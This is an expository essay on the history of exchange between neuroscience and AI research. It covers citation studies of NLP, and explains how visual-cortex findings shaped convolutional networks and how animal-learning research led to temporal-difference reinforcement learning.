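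Hassabis has not concluded that scale is enough. In December 2025 he told the mathematician Hannah Fry on DeepMind's podcast that the company split its effort about equally between scaling and innovation. But the new ideas need not come from studying the brain.

By the time of the COSYNE panel in early 2024, the change had affected DeepMind's staff. Pouget said that DeepMind was "basically shutting down" its neuroscience section, and that people in London were saying neuroscientists should not apply. Stachenfeld, also on the panel, said the work was "shrinking a lot" but "not entirely dead". Many of the neuroscientists had moved to machine learning, often to work on language models. Some used the methods of cognitive science to study those models. Others, including Stachenfeld, were using AI to study the brain, frequently with outside collaborators. This last group's work does connect the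 two fields, but DeepMind's founders had intended to use neuroscience to advance AI.

The panellists disagreed about whether anything had changed more widely. Eva Dyer, who works on machine learning and neural data, said that AI researchers used to ask her how the brain solved some problem, but that fewer had done so in the previous two years. Pouget saw no recent trend. In his view, ideas had flowed from AI to neuroscience for his entire career, and the examples of influence in the other direction were forty or fifty years old. The moderator, Paul Middlebrooks, recalled that about four years earlier David Sussillo had compared the relationship to a pendulum that had swung well towards AI. Middlebrooks thought it had since gone further than anyone expected. The Transmitter's summary of its October 2026 interview with Sussillo leaves room for a swing back, since it suggests that AI may help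 neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may have more to give AI in the long term.

These are impressions, and Dyer and Pouget may both be right about the people they meet. The spread of the word "NeuroAI" is one sign that contact had not collapsed. In a transcript from The Transmitter (2024), Zador says he searched for the word on Google Scholar and found almost no uses before the mid-to-late 2010s. Neuroscientists therefore began using this name for the reunion of AI and neuroscience at about the time Hassabis was losing faith in it.

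### Do the proposed causes fit the dates?

Competition on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing programs, is the explanation that best fits the 1990s. A widely used collection of shared datasets dates from 1987, and Langley thought such comparisons had narrowed the field. But a method can score well on a benchmark wherever the idea came from. Chance and colleagues point out that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, became widely popular only after one won the 2012 contest, decades after researchers had first developed the idea from work on the visual cortex. Benchmark competition therefore helped to push neuroscience aside in the 1990s and later brought back a partly brain-inspired design.

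Benchmarks penalise ideas that take a long time to produce results. Chance and colleagues think AI researchers are keen to try designs based on the brain but lose interest if scores do not improve fairly quickly. Ankit Patel, who works in both fields, told a workshop in March 2024 that neuroscientists generally lack the training and incentives to win AI competitions (National Academies, *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience*, 2024). He also said that building powerful models now requires more data and computing power, not new experiments on brains, and cited Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that building human knowledge into AI tends to hold it back in the long run.

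Industrial employment could explain the first and latest separations, since companies paid for expert systems in the 1980s and for language models in the 2020s. But DeepMind was also a company, and it paid neuroscientists for years. The deciding factor seems to be whether a company already has a method that it can improve by ordinary engineering. Stachenfeld said the mood at Google was that the methods were good, so researchers should pause the science and make the models bigger. Zador compared AI companies to biotechnology firms, which turn discoveries into products but seldom pay for basic research. He said AI companies look three to five years ahead, and he expected them to return to neuroscience when their current methods stop improving.

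This explanation works less well for the reunions. The psychologists in San Diego did their work before expert systems failed; the market for them was still booming in 1986. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field thought they were a dead end. The reunions seem to have depended on a few stubborn people as much as on the state of the dominant method.

Hardware has favoured different kinds of AI at different times. In the 1980s, companies sold computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Deep learning relies on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Hardware can't explain the statistical turn, because in the mid-1990s researchers could run neural networks and support vector machines on the same ordinary workstations. But it helps explain why some ideas from biology have not been widely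 adopted since.

At the MIT CBMM event, Hinton described an idea from the brain that doesn't suit current hardware. Synapses change over many timescales, and he has long wanted networks to have "fast weights", temporary changes in connection strength that depend on what the network has just processed. A GPU is efficient partly because it can push a hundred examples through a network together, using the same weights for all of them. With fast weights, each example needs its own set, and most of that advantage disappears. Engineers know how to build such networks, but Hinton thinks they won't be worthwhile without different hardware. The essay on separate ways in The Transmitter predicts that AI on digital computers will advance as fast as the chips do, while neuroscience "will continue to slowly drift forward".

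Faster publishing is a weaker explanation. AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, while a neuroscientist may need years to train animals, record from their brains and publish the results in a journal. But NIPS was already an annual conference in 1987, when neurobiologists were on the programme. The pace has mattered more as the field has grown. More than 16,000 people registered for the conference in December 2024, by Fesenmaier's count, and Pietro Perona of Caltech guessed at the MIT event that about 50,000 people were trying things out. By the time a neuroscientist has tested an idea about one network design, engineers may have moved on to another.

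The last proposed cause lies within neuroscience. Researchers can now map the wiring of large pieces of brain and record from huge numbers of cells, but Chance and colleagues think it is unclear how to turn all this detail into a usable algorithm. They suggest that Hubel and Wiesel's account of the visual cortex influenced AI partly because it was simple, and that its lack of anatomical confirmation may even have helped. The largest public programmes of this kind, the American BRAIN Initiative and Europe's Human Brain Project, began in 2013, much too late to explain what happened to NIPS.

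Neuroscientists have looked for details of the brain that would be useful to AI. Zador spent his doctorate studying the calculations that neurons perform in their branches, hoping to find what artificial networks lacked, but concluded that this was not the key missing ingredient. Pouget told the COSYNE audience that many laboratories were "desperately trying" to find a use for the cortex's many cell types, its layers and its feedback connections, but that nothing very convincing had emerged. He said that if he had to bet on who would influence AI over the next couple of decades, he would choose cognitive scientists over neuroscientists like himself.

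## What do citation records show?

Dyer and Pouget disagreed about whether AI researchers had lost interest in the brain, and each based their view on the people they knew. Citations provide broader evidence. A researcher who uses an idea from a psychology paper usually cites that paper, so one can check how often AI papers cite work on minds and brains, and whether that has changed.

In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) used the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of scholarly papers, to trace references from AI as a whole to other fields from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers referred strongly to philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones refer most strongly to mathematics and computer science. Geography and art are surprising, and may reflect how the database sorts old papers more than what AI's founders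 were reading. Co-author Iyad Rahwan's website summary, *evolution of AI*, also lists "the diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science" among the main trends.

This fits Langley's complaint that machine learning had narrowed to classification and test scores. But AI's reliance on psychology can fall even if no researcher abandons psychology. If a thousand engineers join a field of a hundred psychologists, the average reference list will change a lot, even if the psychologists keep reading what they read before.

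### Language research

The most detailed count covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. Software assigned each cited paper to one or more of 23 fields with 86% accuracy.

About 82% of the citations went to computer science. Linguistics received 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. An average paper in the collection makes about 40 citations, so roughly three go to linguistics and one to psychology. Computer science's share of NLP's citations rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020.

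Wahle and colleagues also summarised the spread of citations in a single number, the Citation Field Diversity Index. To calculate it, take the fraction of citations that goes to each field, square each fraction, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1:

index = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₂₃²)

Here *p*₁ is the fraction of citations going to the first field, *p*₂ the fraction going to the second, and so on. The index is the probability that two citations drawn at random belong to different fields (putting the first one back before drawing the second). It is 0 if all citations go to one field and about 0.96 if they are spread evenly over all 23.

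Suppose a paper has ten references, five to computer science, four to linguistics and one to psychology. The squared shares are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, and the index is one minus their sum, or 0.58. A later paper also has ten references, eight to computer science and two to psychology. Its squared shares are 0.64 and 0.04, so the index is 0.32. Diversity has fallen by almost half, although the number of references to psychology has doubled. The index measures how concentrated the citations are, and it would be the same if the two psychology references had been to business papers instead.

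The paper's abstract reports that the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but in the detailed results 0.31 is the figure for citations that NLP papers receive. The index for citations that they make, which is the relevant one for what NLP researchers read, fell by 0.18 to about 0.4 between 1980 and 2020, while the average for all 23 fields rose by 0.08.

Even 0.4 is hard to reconcile with the percentages. If 83% of citations go to computer science, that field alone adds 0.69 to the sum of squares, so the index can't be above 0.31. Perhaps Wahle and colleagues calculated it differently from the printed formula. The direction of the change is clear either way, but the percentages are safer evidence of its size.

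Among the fields NLP papers cite, linguistics shows the clearest decline. Its share of citations to fields other than computer science fell from 60.3% in 2000 to 26.9% in 2020, which would be less than 5% of all NLP citations. The complaint about psychology is harder to assess, because psychology's share of these outside citations grew rapidly while outside citations fell from about 46% of the total in 1990 to 17% in 2020. Psychology's share would have had to grow 2.7 times over that period to remain the same proportion of all citations.

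Wahle and colleagues think psychology's rise probably comes from applications that use psychological models of behaviour, emotion and well-being. This is a different kind of contact from the one that critics say AI has lost. An engineer might take a list of basic emotions from a psychologist and train a network to label messages with them. This uses psychology, but the network could have the same architecture and learning rule if it sorted messages by topic instead.

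NLP papers have also become more likely to cite each other. The share of their citations that went to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020. By 2022 it had only reached the average for all fields. There was little NLP to cite in 1980, and Wahle and colleagues accept that the field's growth may explain part of the trend, but they point out that other fields were growing too and did not change in the same way.

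Wahle and colleagues found that before 2000, the most-cited NLP papers tended to have the most varied references. Between 2010 and 2020 the pattern reversed, and the most-cited papers drew on a narrower range of fields. They find this alarming because young researchers learn from famous papers how to write their own. But if citations are any guide to usefulness, the result also counts slightly against the idea that wide reading leads to better AI, because the most useful work of the 2010s seems to have needed less of it.

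These figures are only partial evidence. The 23 fields include psychology but not neuroscience or cognitive science, so a paper about neurons would have to be counted under biology, medicine or another field. The ACL Anthology also leaves out general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, where the transformer first appeared. The data stop in 2022, before most of today's research on large language models was published.

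A more recent paper, *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), examines the psychology cited in 1,006 papers on language models from 2023 to 2025. It maps citations between six areas of psychology, including social cognition and neural mechanisms, and eight topics in language-model research. Most of the eight topics concern what a model can do or how people might use it, such as reasoning, social intelligence, education, and bias and morality. The topic closest to how models work is "model adaptation and efficiency". The map shows which areas and topics are linked, but not psychology's share of all references in the field, so we can't use it to update the 2.6% figure.

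Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) found enough work of this kind to review it stage by stage in *A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs*, and they too describe gaps in how researchers apply the theories. Their review is further evidence that contact with psychology continues, but it is not a count either.

### AI inside neuroscience

Fontaine (2025) argues in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* that AI and neuroscience "are continuing to grow together", which seems to contradict the story of decline. Fontaine mentions, and disagrees with, the many writers who regret AI's growing distance from brain research.

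Fontaine searched the titles and abstracts of 855,691 papers published in neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2020 for words associated with AI, and found them in 26,374 papers, about 3% of the total. Fontaine then mapped the papers by subject, using a language model to measure how similar their titles and abstracts were, and divided the map into nine regions to see where AI had spread. Since the 1990s, AI's growth in neuroscience has been most closely tied to the study of neurodegenerative diseases. Citations between the papers suggested that AI methods developed in one part of neuroscience mostly stayed there.

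Fontaine's figures measure the use of AI within neuroscience, but the complaint is about the influence of neuroscience on AI. The total would include a neurologist's paper in a neuroscience journal about a program trained to find early signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Because Fontaine included no conference proceedings, it would miss a NeurIPS paper by an AI researcher who designed a new kind of network after reading about the hippocampus. Neuroscientists' growing use of AI would therefore produce the same figures even if AI researchers ignored neuroscience completely.

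In an earlier and more relevant study, Fontaine and colleagues (2024, *Applied Network Science*) examined which disciplines influence AI research published in neuroscience journals. They found that technical and scientific fields outside neuroscience have become the main influence since the 1990s.

Other evidence for a close relationship often has the same limitation. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research on new technologies, counts English-language articles that combine AI and neuroscience. Between 2019 and 2024, the annual number grew by 57% for the United States, 144% for China and 254% for India, but these articles apply AI to neuroscience. The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025) also attributes part of its list to a surge in AI research, but the listed papers are in neuroscience, and their popularity does not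 show whether engineers read them.

### Tools one way and old ideas the other

In an October 2026 analysis of citations in both directions, Duarte found a growing but "narrow and tool-heavy" connection between AI and neuroscience. According to the summary in The Transmitter, neuroscience mostly borrows tools from AI, while much of what AI borrows is classical concepts.

If that is right, a rising number of citations from AI to neuroscience could mean less than it seems to. An AI researcher who cites Hebb's 1949 account of learning acknowledges a real but old influence. AI papers could contain thousands of such citations even if the field had taken nothing from the past thirty years of brain research. This would fit Pouget's remark that the examples of neuroscience influencing AI were forty or fifty years old. It would also explain how Duarte can report growing links between the fields and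 still think that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI.

The Transmitter published two replies. One of them, *The rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers represents a substantial footprint*, relies on the difference between the share of AI papers that draw on neuroscience and the number that do. Suppose AI researchers publish 1,000 papers in one year, and 100 of them draw on neuroscience. Some years later they publish 50,000, of which 500 draw on neuroscience. The share has fallen from 10% to 1%, but the number of papers that draw on neuroscience is five times as large.

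Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on the question. The share is the better guide to what a typical AI researcher knows about the brain and whether a new student is likely to encounter the subject. But a few people are enough to develop an idea. If 100 papers a year were once enough to keep brain-inspired AI going, 500 should be more than enough, however many other papers are published. So the fall in share that Frank and colleagues and Wahle and colleagues found is good evidence that the study of minds has become less central to AI, but poor evidence that less of this work is going on.

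The same reply adds that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. This argument is weaker because the parallels may have arisen independently, and counting brain-like features cannot show which were borrowed.

The other reply, *Citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI*, proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields, and concedes that this is less quantitative. People who have worked in both fields, as Sussillo has, can pass on in conversation ideas that never appear in a reference list, but their careers alone do not show which ideas, if any, they passed on.

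### Why citations and influence can differ

A citation count would be badly misleading for two of the founding documents of computing. McCulloch and Pitts's paper cited only works of logic, so the count would show no influence from neuroscience. Von Neumann's report on the EDVAC cited only McCulloch and Pitts's paper, so if we classed that paper as neuroscience, the count would show the EDVAC as entirely a product of brain research.

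Citations overstate influence when researchers add them out of courtesy or for decoration. A paper may open by saying that the brain learns by changing its synapses, cite a neuroscientist, and then describe a method derived from mathematics alone. Wahle and colleagues acknowledge that some cited works influence a paper much more than others. Citation counts also give full weight to work that researchers have misunderstood or misapplied, a problem Jiang and colleagues allude to in their subtitle, *How AI Research (Mis)Engages with Psychology*.

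Other citation habits make influence look smaller than it is. Nobody cites McCulloch and Pitts every time they use an artificial neuron, because the idea is too familiar. Researchers also tend to cite the version of an idea that they read. If one AI paper adapts a finding from psychology and a thousand later papers build on it, most may cite only the AI paper. Wahle and colleagues suggest that something like this may be happening in NLP. This could make psychology's influence appear to decline just as one of its ideas was becoming more useful.

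Industrial secrecy is a growing problem for citation counts. Frank reports in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that companies have overtaken universities as the central hubs of AI research. Companies publish some of their work but often keep the details of their best models secret. A company could therefore borrow an idea from neuroscience, or drop one, without leaving any trace in the citation record.

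Even so, a large fall in these fields' share of citations probably reflects a real change in what AI researchers read. Citation counts don't measure how much that reading contributed to AI's progress, because one important borrowed idea could contribute more than ten thousand perfunctory citations while adding only one to the total.

Failures are missing from the record too. *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026), a blog post, points out that we mostly hear about brain-inspired ideas that worked, because those lead to published papers or profitable products. If ten laboratories try an idea from neuroscience and one succeeds, the literature may contain only the success. Even when an idea succeeds, the post argues, it is often extremely difficult to tell whether the idea itself or some detail of how the engineers implemented it made the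 difference, because training a model involves a great deal of debugging and adjustment.

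## Did research on the visual cortex shape image-recognition networks?

Convolutional networks are the usual example of neuroscience helping AI. The National Academies workshop report cites them and Rosenblatt's perceptron as evidence that the brain's architecture inspired machine learning. *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual account, in which Kunihiko Fukushima designed a network that mimicked what Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex, and LeCun and his colleagues later made such networks practical. This account is right about who influenced whom, but the feature that did most to make the networks practical did not come from Hubel and Wiesel's findings.

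### What Hubel and Wiesel recorded

In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) investigated what makes a single cell in the visual cortex fire. They anaesthetised 24 cats, lowered fine tungsten electrodes into the cortex and shone patterns of light into the cats' eyes. They studied 45 cells closely, for two to nine hours each. A typical cell responded only to light in one small region, its receptive field.

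Cells in the retina respond best to round spots, but most of these cortical cells did not. One cell fired when light fell on a narrow vertical strip and was suppressed when light fell on either side of it. A vertical slit of light, one degree wide and eight degrees tall, made the cell fire strongly because it covered the strip and missed the sides. A horizontal slit had no effect because it covered a little of the strip and more of the sides. In effect, the cell detected a line at a particular angle in a particular place.

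In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) sorted 303 cells into two types. The 233 simple cells, like the one above, needed a line or edge at the right angle and position. The 70 complex cells also needed the right angle, but the exact position mattered much less. One of them responded to a vertical edge almost anywhere in a region spanning 16 degrees of the visual field.

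Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle but have receptive fields in slightly different places. An edge at that angle would activate at least one of the simple cells wherever it fell in the complex cell's receptive field, and that simple cell would excite the complex cell. They inferred this wiring from the cells' responses and had no direct evidence for it. They called their proposals "obviously tentative", and in a paper on monkeys they called the idea of such a hierarchy "possibly over-simplified" (Hubel and Wiesel, 1968).

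### The neocognitron

In 1975 Fukushima, a researcher at Japan's public broadcaster NHK, published a network that learned to recognise patterns but treated the same pattern in a new position as a different one. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) solved this problem with a design taken from Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchical model of the visual cortex.

The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells, which correspond to simple cells, with layers of C-cells, which correspond to complex cells. Suppose the input is a letter A. One group of S-cells responds to a peak like the one at the top of the letter, each at a different position. A C-cell responds if any nearby S-cell in this group detects a peak, so it still responds if the letter moves slightly. S-cells in the next layer respond to combinations of features, such as a peak with two junctions in roughly the right places below it. After three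 rounds of this, a single C-cell responds to the whole letter, wherever it is.

Fukushima trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, showing it each one 20 times in random positions, without labels. Whenever an S-cell gave the strongest response in its area, the program strengthened the connections that had activated it, then made the same change to every other cell in its group. After training, each digit activated its own C-cell in the last layer. The network could also learn all ten digits, but only if Fukushima adjusted its settings very carefully. He thought it needed more groups of cells, but his computer did not have enough memory for them.

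Fukushima knew that some complex cells receive signals that bypass the simple cells, and he treated the hierarchy as a description of only the main flow of information. He also extended it well beyond the stages Hubel and Wiesel had described, encouraged by reports of cells in monkeys that responded to shapes as specific as the silhouette of a monkey's hand.

He had much less evidence for making every cell in a group change in the same way. He admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses do this, or how they could. His best evidence was that fish and amphibians regrow orderly connections between eye and brain after an injury, which does not show that distant cells learn identical filters.

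### What LeCun and colleagues changed

The neocognitron's S-cells learned which patterns were common in the input, but they got no feedback on which patterns helped to distinguish a 3 from an 8. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, kept a similar architecture and trained all of it with backpropagation on labelled examples, most of which were handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The network misread 3.4% of the test digits. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010) report in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* that by the late 1990s, a system built around its successors was reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States.

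The network relied on weight sharing, which means using the same filter at every position. Its input was a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels fits into such a grid in 24 positions across and 24 down, so a complete map of the filter's responses has 576 units. The number of values that the network must learn for this one map depends on how its units are connected:

- If every unit connects to every pixel, each needs 784 weights and a bias (a constant added to its total). That makes 576 × 785 = 452,160 values.
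- If each unit connects only to its own 5 by 5 patch, it needs 25 weights and a bias. That makes 576 × 26 = 14,976 values.
- If all the units also share one filter, the whole map needs 26 values.

Local connections therefore reduce the number by a factor of about 30, and sharing reduces it by a further factor of 576. In total, LeCun and colleagues' network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate values to learn. This mattered because they had fewer than 10,000 training examples, and a network with too many adjustable values can memorise its examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. Sharing also meant that a stroke in one corner of an image helped train the detector for every other part.

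LeCun and colleagues gave engineering reasons for these choices. Detecting local features was a well-known way to recognise shapes, and a detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful elsewhere. They credited weight sharing to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's chapter in the 1986 connectionist volumes. They called their design "reminiscent of the Neocognitron" but did not cite Hubel and Wiesel. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), the group's journal article on the same problem, describes the constraints in its abstract as coming from "the task domain".

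Twenty-one years later, LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet gave biology more credit. They placed convolutional networks in a class they named "Multi-Stage Hubel-Wiesel Architectures" and traced the idea to the 1962 paper. Both accounts can be true if the biology reached LeCun mainly through Fukushima, an indirect influence that a citation count would miss.

### Did the networks succeed by ignoring the recordings?

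Gershman argues that weight sharing contradicted the evidence from the start. It assumes that receptive fields are shifted copies of one another, but in 1959 Hubel and Wiesel had reported fields that varied in shape and ranged from about 4 to 10 degrees across. Some had a narrow centre and broad sides, while others had a broad centre and narrow sides. Some had unequal sides, and in a few Hubel and Wiesel could find only two regions. Gershman also lists properties that the neocognitron left out, such as cells' preferences for one eye or for movement in one direction. In his account, the assumption was useful because it left so few weights to learn.

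Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The neocognitron had 24 groups of S-cells in each layer, each with its own filter, and only cells within a group had to be shifted copies of one another, so cells with different shapes of receptive field could sit side by side. Differences in size are more of a problem, especially because receptive fields tend to get larger away from the centre of gaze, and a cell with a large field cannot be an exact copy of a cell with a small one. Gershman takes this point from a 1974 paper by Hubel and Wiesel that Fukushima did not cite. But they had already reported the tendency in a 1962 paper that he did cite, so the contrary evidence was available to him.

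However, Hubel and Wiesel's own explanation of complex cells used something like shifted copies, a set of simple cells that preferred the same angle in slightly different places. Fukushima made the copies exact and extended them across the whole image. That went far beyond the evidence, but it exaggerated an idea that was already in the 1962 paper.

The usual reply to Gershman is that the other main features, local filters and the alternation of detection with pooling (combining neighbouring responses, as the C-cells do), did come from the recordings. This is more convincing for the alternation, which Fukushima took directly from simple and complex cells. LeCun and colleagues kept it, but replaced the C-cells with layers that averaged neighbouring responses. Local filters also have a second source. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio trace them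 to the perceptron in the early 1960s, "almost simultaneous" with Hubel and Wiesel's discovery. Engineers would probably have used local filters even without the recordings.

### The four tests, feature by feature

| Feature | Did the designers know of the finding? | Did it determine their choice? | Does the design keep the biological detail? | Does performance fall without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
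| Local filters | Yes | Partly, since perceptrons already had them | Roughly, but with one size of filter per layer | A little, in LeCun's early test |
| Detection alternating with pooling | Yes | Yes, for Fukushima | In outline | Not necessarily, since other steps can replace pooling |
| The same filter everywhere | Fukushima knew that direct evidence was lacking | No, he wanted recognition that did not depend on position | No | A lot, when training data are scarce |

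The best evidence on performance is an experiment that LeCun published earlier in 1989, in *Generalization and Network Design Strategies*. He trained several networks on 320 digits and tested them on another 160. A fully connected network with one hidden layer got 87% right. A network with local connections but no sharing got 88.5%. Sharing filters in one layer raised the score to 94%, and sharing them in two raised it to 98.4%. The networks differed in other ways too, and 160 digits is a small test, but the result supports Gershman, because most of the improvement came with filter sharing, which went beyond the recordings, and little came with local connections, which have a clear counterpart in the cortex.

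The advantage of built-in structure depends on how much training data there is. Martin and Pittman, who also trained networks to read handwritten characters, found that with a large training set the arrangement and number of connections had "surprisingly little effect" on how well a network handled new examples. Built-in structure gives a network information about images that it would otherwise have to learn, so it helps most when there are few images to learn from.

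Pooling has been easier to replace. According to LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, some convolutional networks had no separate pooling layers by 2010. These networks instead moved each filter several pixels at a time, which shrinks the feature map much as pooling does.

The same paper tested another detail from neuroscience, a step that makes neighbouring responses compete. On a test with 101 kinds of object, removing this step from their best network reduced its accuracy from 65.5% to 60.5%. A similar step reduced the error rate by just over one percentage point in AlexNet, the network with which Hinton and his students won in 2012. But in 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of Oxford University found that it did not improve their deeper network, and engineers soon stopped using it.

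Engineers can also drop a biological detail and later bring it back for other reasons. In 1980, Fukushima used a rule that replaces negative totals with zero, in cells whose outputs stood for firing rates, which cannot be negative. LeCun and colleagues used a smooth curve instead, and AlexNet returned to Fukushima's rule because it made training much faster. Chen and colleagues describe the rule as an engineering improvement on an older, biologically inspired formula, but it already had a biological interpretation in Fukushima's work.

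The convolutional network came only partly from research on the visual cortex. Its alternation of detection and pooling was derived from that research, although from a hypothesis about wiring and not an established fact. Its local filters are closer to loose inspiration. Fukushima used weight sharing to solve an engineering problem, and backpropagation owed nothing to the visual cortex. Grimaldi (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, similarly concludes that Hubel and Wiesel influenced these networks, but that signal processing and optimisation did too, and that the networks were never completely derived from biology.

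### After 2012

AlexNet recognisably descended from the 1989 network, but it had more layers, far more computing power and about 1.3 million training images. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Convolutional networks then dominated computer vision for most of a decade, and neuroscientists began using them to predict activity in the visual cortex.

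In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and treats them much as a language model treats words. From the first layer, any patch can draw on information from any other, however far apart, and the network does not alternate between detection and pooling. It still applies the same weights to every patch. The vision transformer therefore keeps the weight sharing that Fukushima added himself, but drops most of what he took from Hubel and Wiesel.

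Vision transformers did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on the images used to train AlexNet. They did better when trained on up to 300 million images, as one would expect from Martin and Pittman's result.

By 2025 most of the largest general-purpose vision models were transformers. Convolutional networks remain useful where computing power or training data are limited, as on phones or in medical imaging. The largest of the DINOv3 vision models that Meta released in August 2025 was a transformer with about seven billion weights, but the company also trained small convolutional networks to imitate it on cheaper hardware. The transformers themselves also use convolution, since cutting an image into patches and applying the same weights to each is a convolution whose filter moves one whole patch at a time.

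## Did research on animal learning shape reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, takes its central idea from psychology. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes and timed their escapes. A cat could get out and reach food by doing something such as clawing at a string. At first it scratched at everything until it escaped by accident, but with practice its time might fall from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike concluded that an action followed by satisfaction becomes more likely in the same situation, which he called the Law of Effect.

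AI researchers adopted this idea early. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that made a random choice whenever its next action was not already set. A "pleasure" signal made the choice permanent, and a "pain" signal cancelled it.

In Ivan Pavlov's experiments, by contrast, food arrived whatever the animal did. A dog that repeatedly heard a sound before being fed began to salivate at the sound. The dog had learned to expect food, whereas Thorndike's cats had learned which actions to take. Reinforcement learning eventually combined both kinds of learning, but its best-known algorithm came from research on expectation.

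### Learning from surprise

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant an electric shock was coming. He then gave them the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock. Rats without the earlier training learned about the light normally, but these rats learned very little about it, so pairing a cue with an outcome was evidently not enough to produce learning.

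Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 by proposing that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. For each cue, their rule is:

Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

*V* is the strength of the cue's association with the outcome, and Δ*V* is the change in that strength after one trial. *α* depends on how noticeable the cue is, and *β* on how quickly animals learn about this outcome. *λ* is the greatest strength the outcome can support. Σ*V* is the combined strength of all the cues present, so the part in brackets measures surprise. In Kamin's experiment, if *λ* is 1 and the noise already has a strength of 1, the surprise is zero and the light gains no strength.

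Engineers already had almost the same formula, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published in 1960 as a way to train simple pattern-recognition devices. Psychologists had found good evidence that animals learn roughly like this, but they had not given engineers a new way to correct errors.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule also treats each trial as a single event, ignoring the order and timing of cues within it. It therefore cannot explain second-order conditioning. If a dog has learned that a sound means food, and is then shown a light followed by the sound but no food, it may begin to salivate at the light. According to the rule, the light should lose strength, because the dog expected food and got none.

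### Value that moves to earlier cues

Temporal-difference learning deals with this by updating predictions from moment to moment. It first calculates an error:

*δ*ₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + *γV*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

It then adjusts the earlier prediction:

new *V*(*s*ₜ) = old *V*(*s*ₜ) + *αδ*ₜ

Here *s*ₜ is the situation at time *t*, and *V*(*s*ₜ) is its value, the learner's current estimate of all the reward still to come. *r*ₜ₊₁ is the reward at the next step, and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the next situation. *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. *δ*ₜ is the prediction error, and *α* is now the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the learner corrects.

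Suppose a tone is followed by a delay and then a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (*γ* = 1), and the tone and delay both start with a value of 0. The trial ends with the reward, so nothing after it has any value.

- **Trial one.** When the tone gives way to the delay, there is no reward and the delay is worth nothing, so the error is 0 and the tone stays at 0. When the reward arrives, the error is 1 − 0 = 1. Half of that goes to the delay, which is now worth 0.5.
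- **Trial two.** When the tone gives way to the delay, there is still no reward, but the delay is worth 0.5. The error is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the tone rises to 0.25. When the reward arrives, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the delay rises to 0.75.

Although no reward came straight after the tone, it gained value on the second trial because the delay that followed it had already become valuable. After many trials, both the tone and the delay will be worth almost 1. Lecture slides from Princeton University (2022) describe the method as "basically a generalization of R-W to real time" that also explains second-order conditioning.

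This is useful in any task where the reward comes late. A backgammon program gets its reward only at the end of the game, but it can learn from each move by comparing its estimated chances of winning before and after. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM used the method to train a neural network called TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself and came to play nearly as well as the best humans.

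### What Sutton and Barto took from psychology

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, in a group informally called the Brain Theory Group. Barto was a postdoctoral researcher there in the late 1970s, and Sutton, whose first degree was in psychology, was his first doctoral student. Their job was to investigate Harry Klopf's proposal that individual neurons are hedonists, each seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Barto calls this "a kind of a crazy idea" in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview about the work that won the pair the 2024 Turing Award. Sutton says Klopf was disappointed that machine learning had turned into pattern recognition, and persuaded the US Air Force to fund the project.

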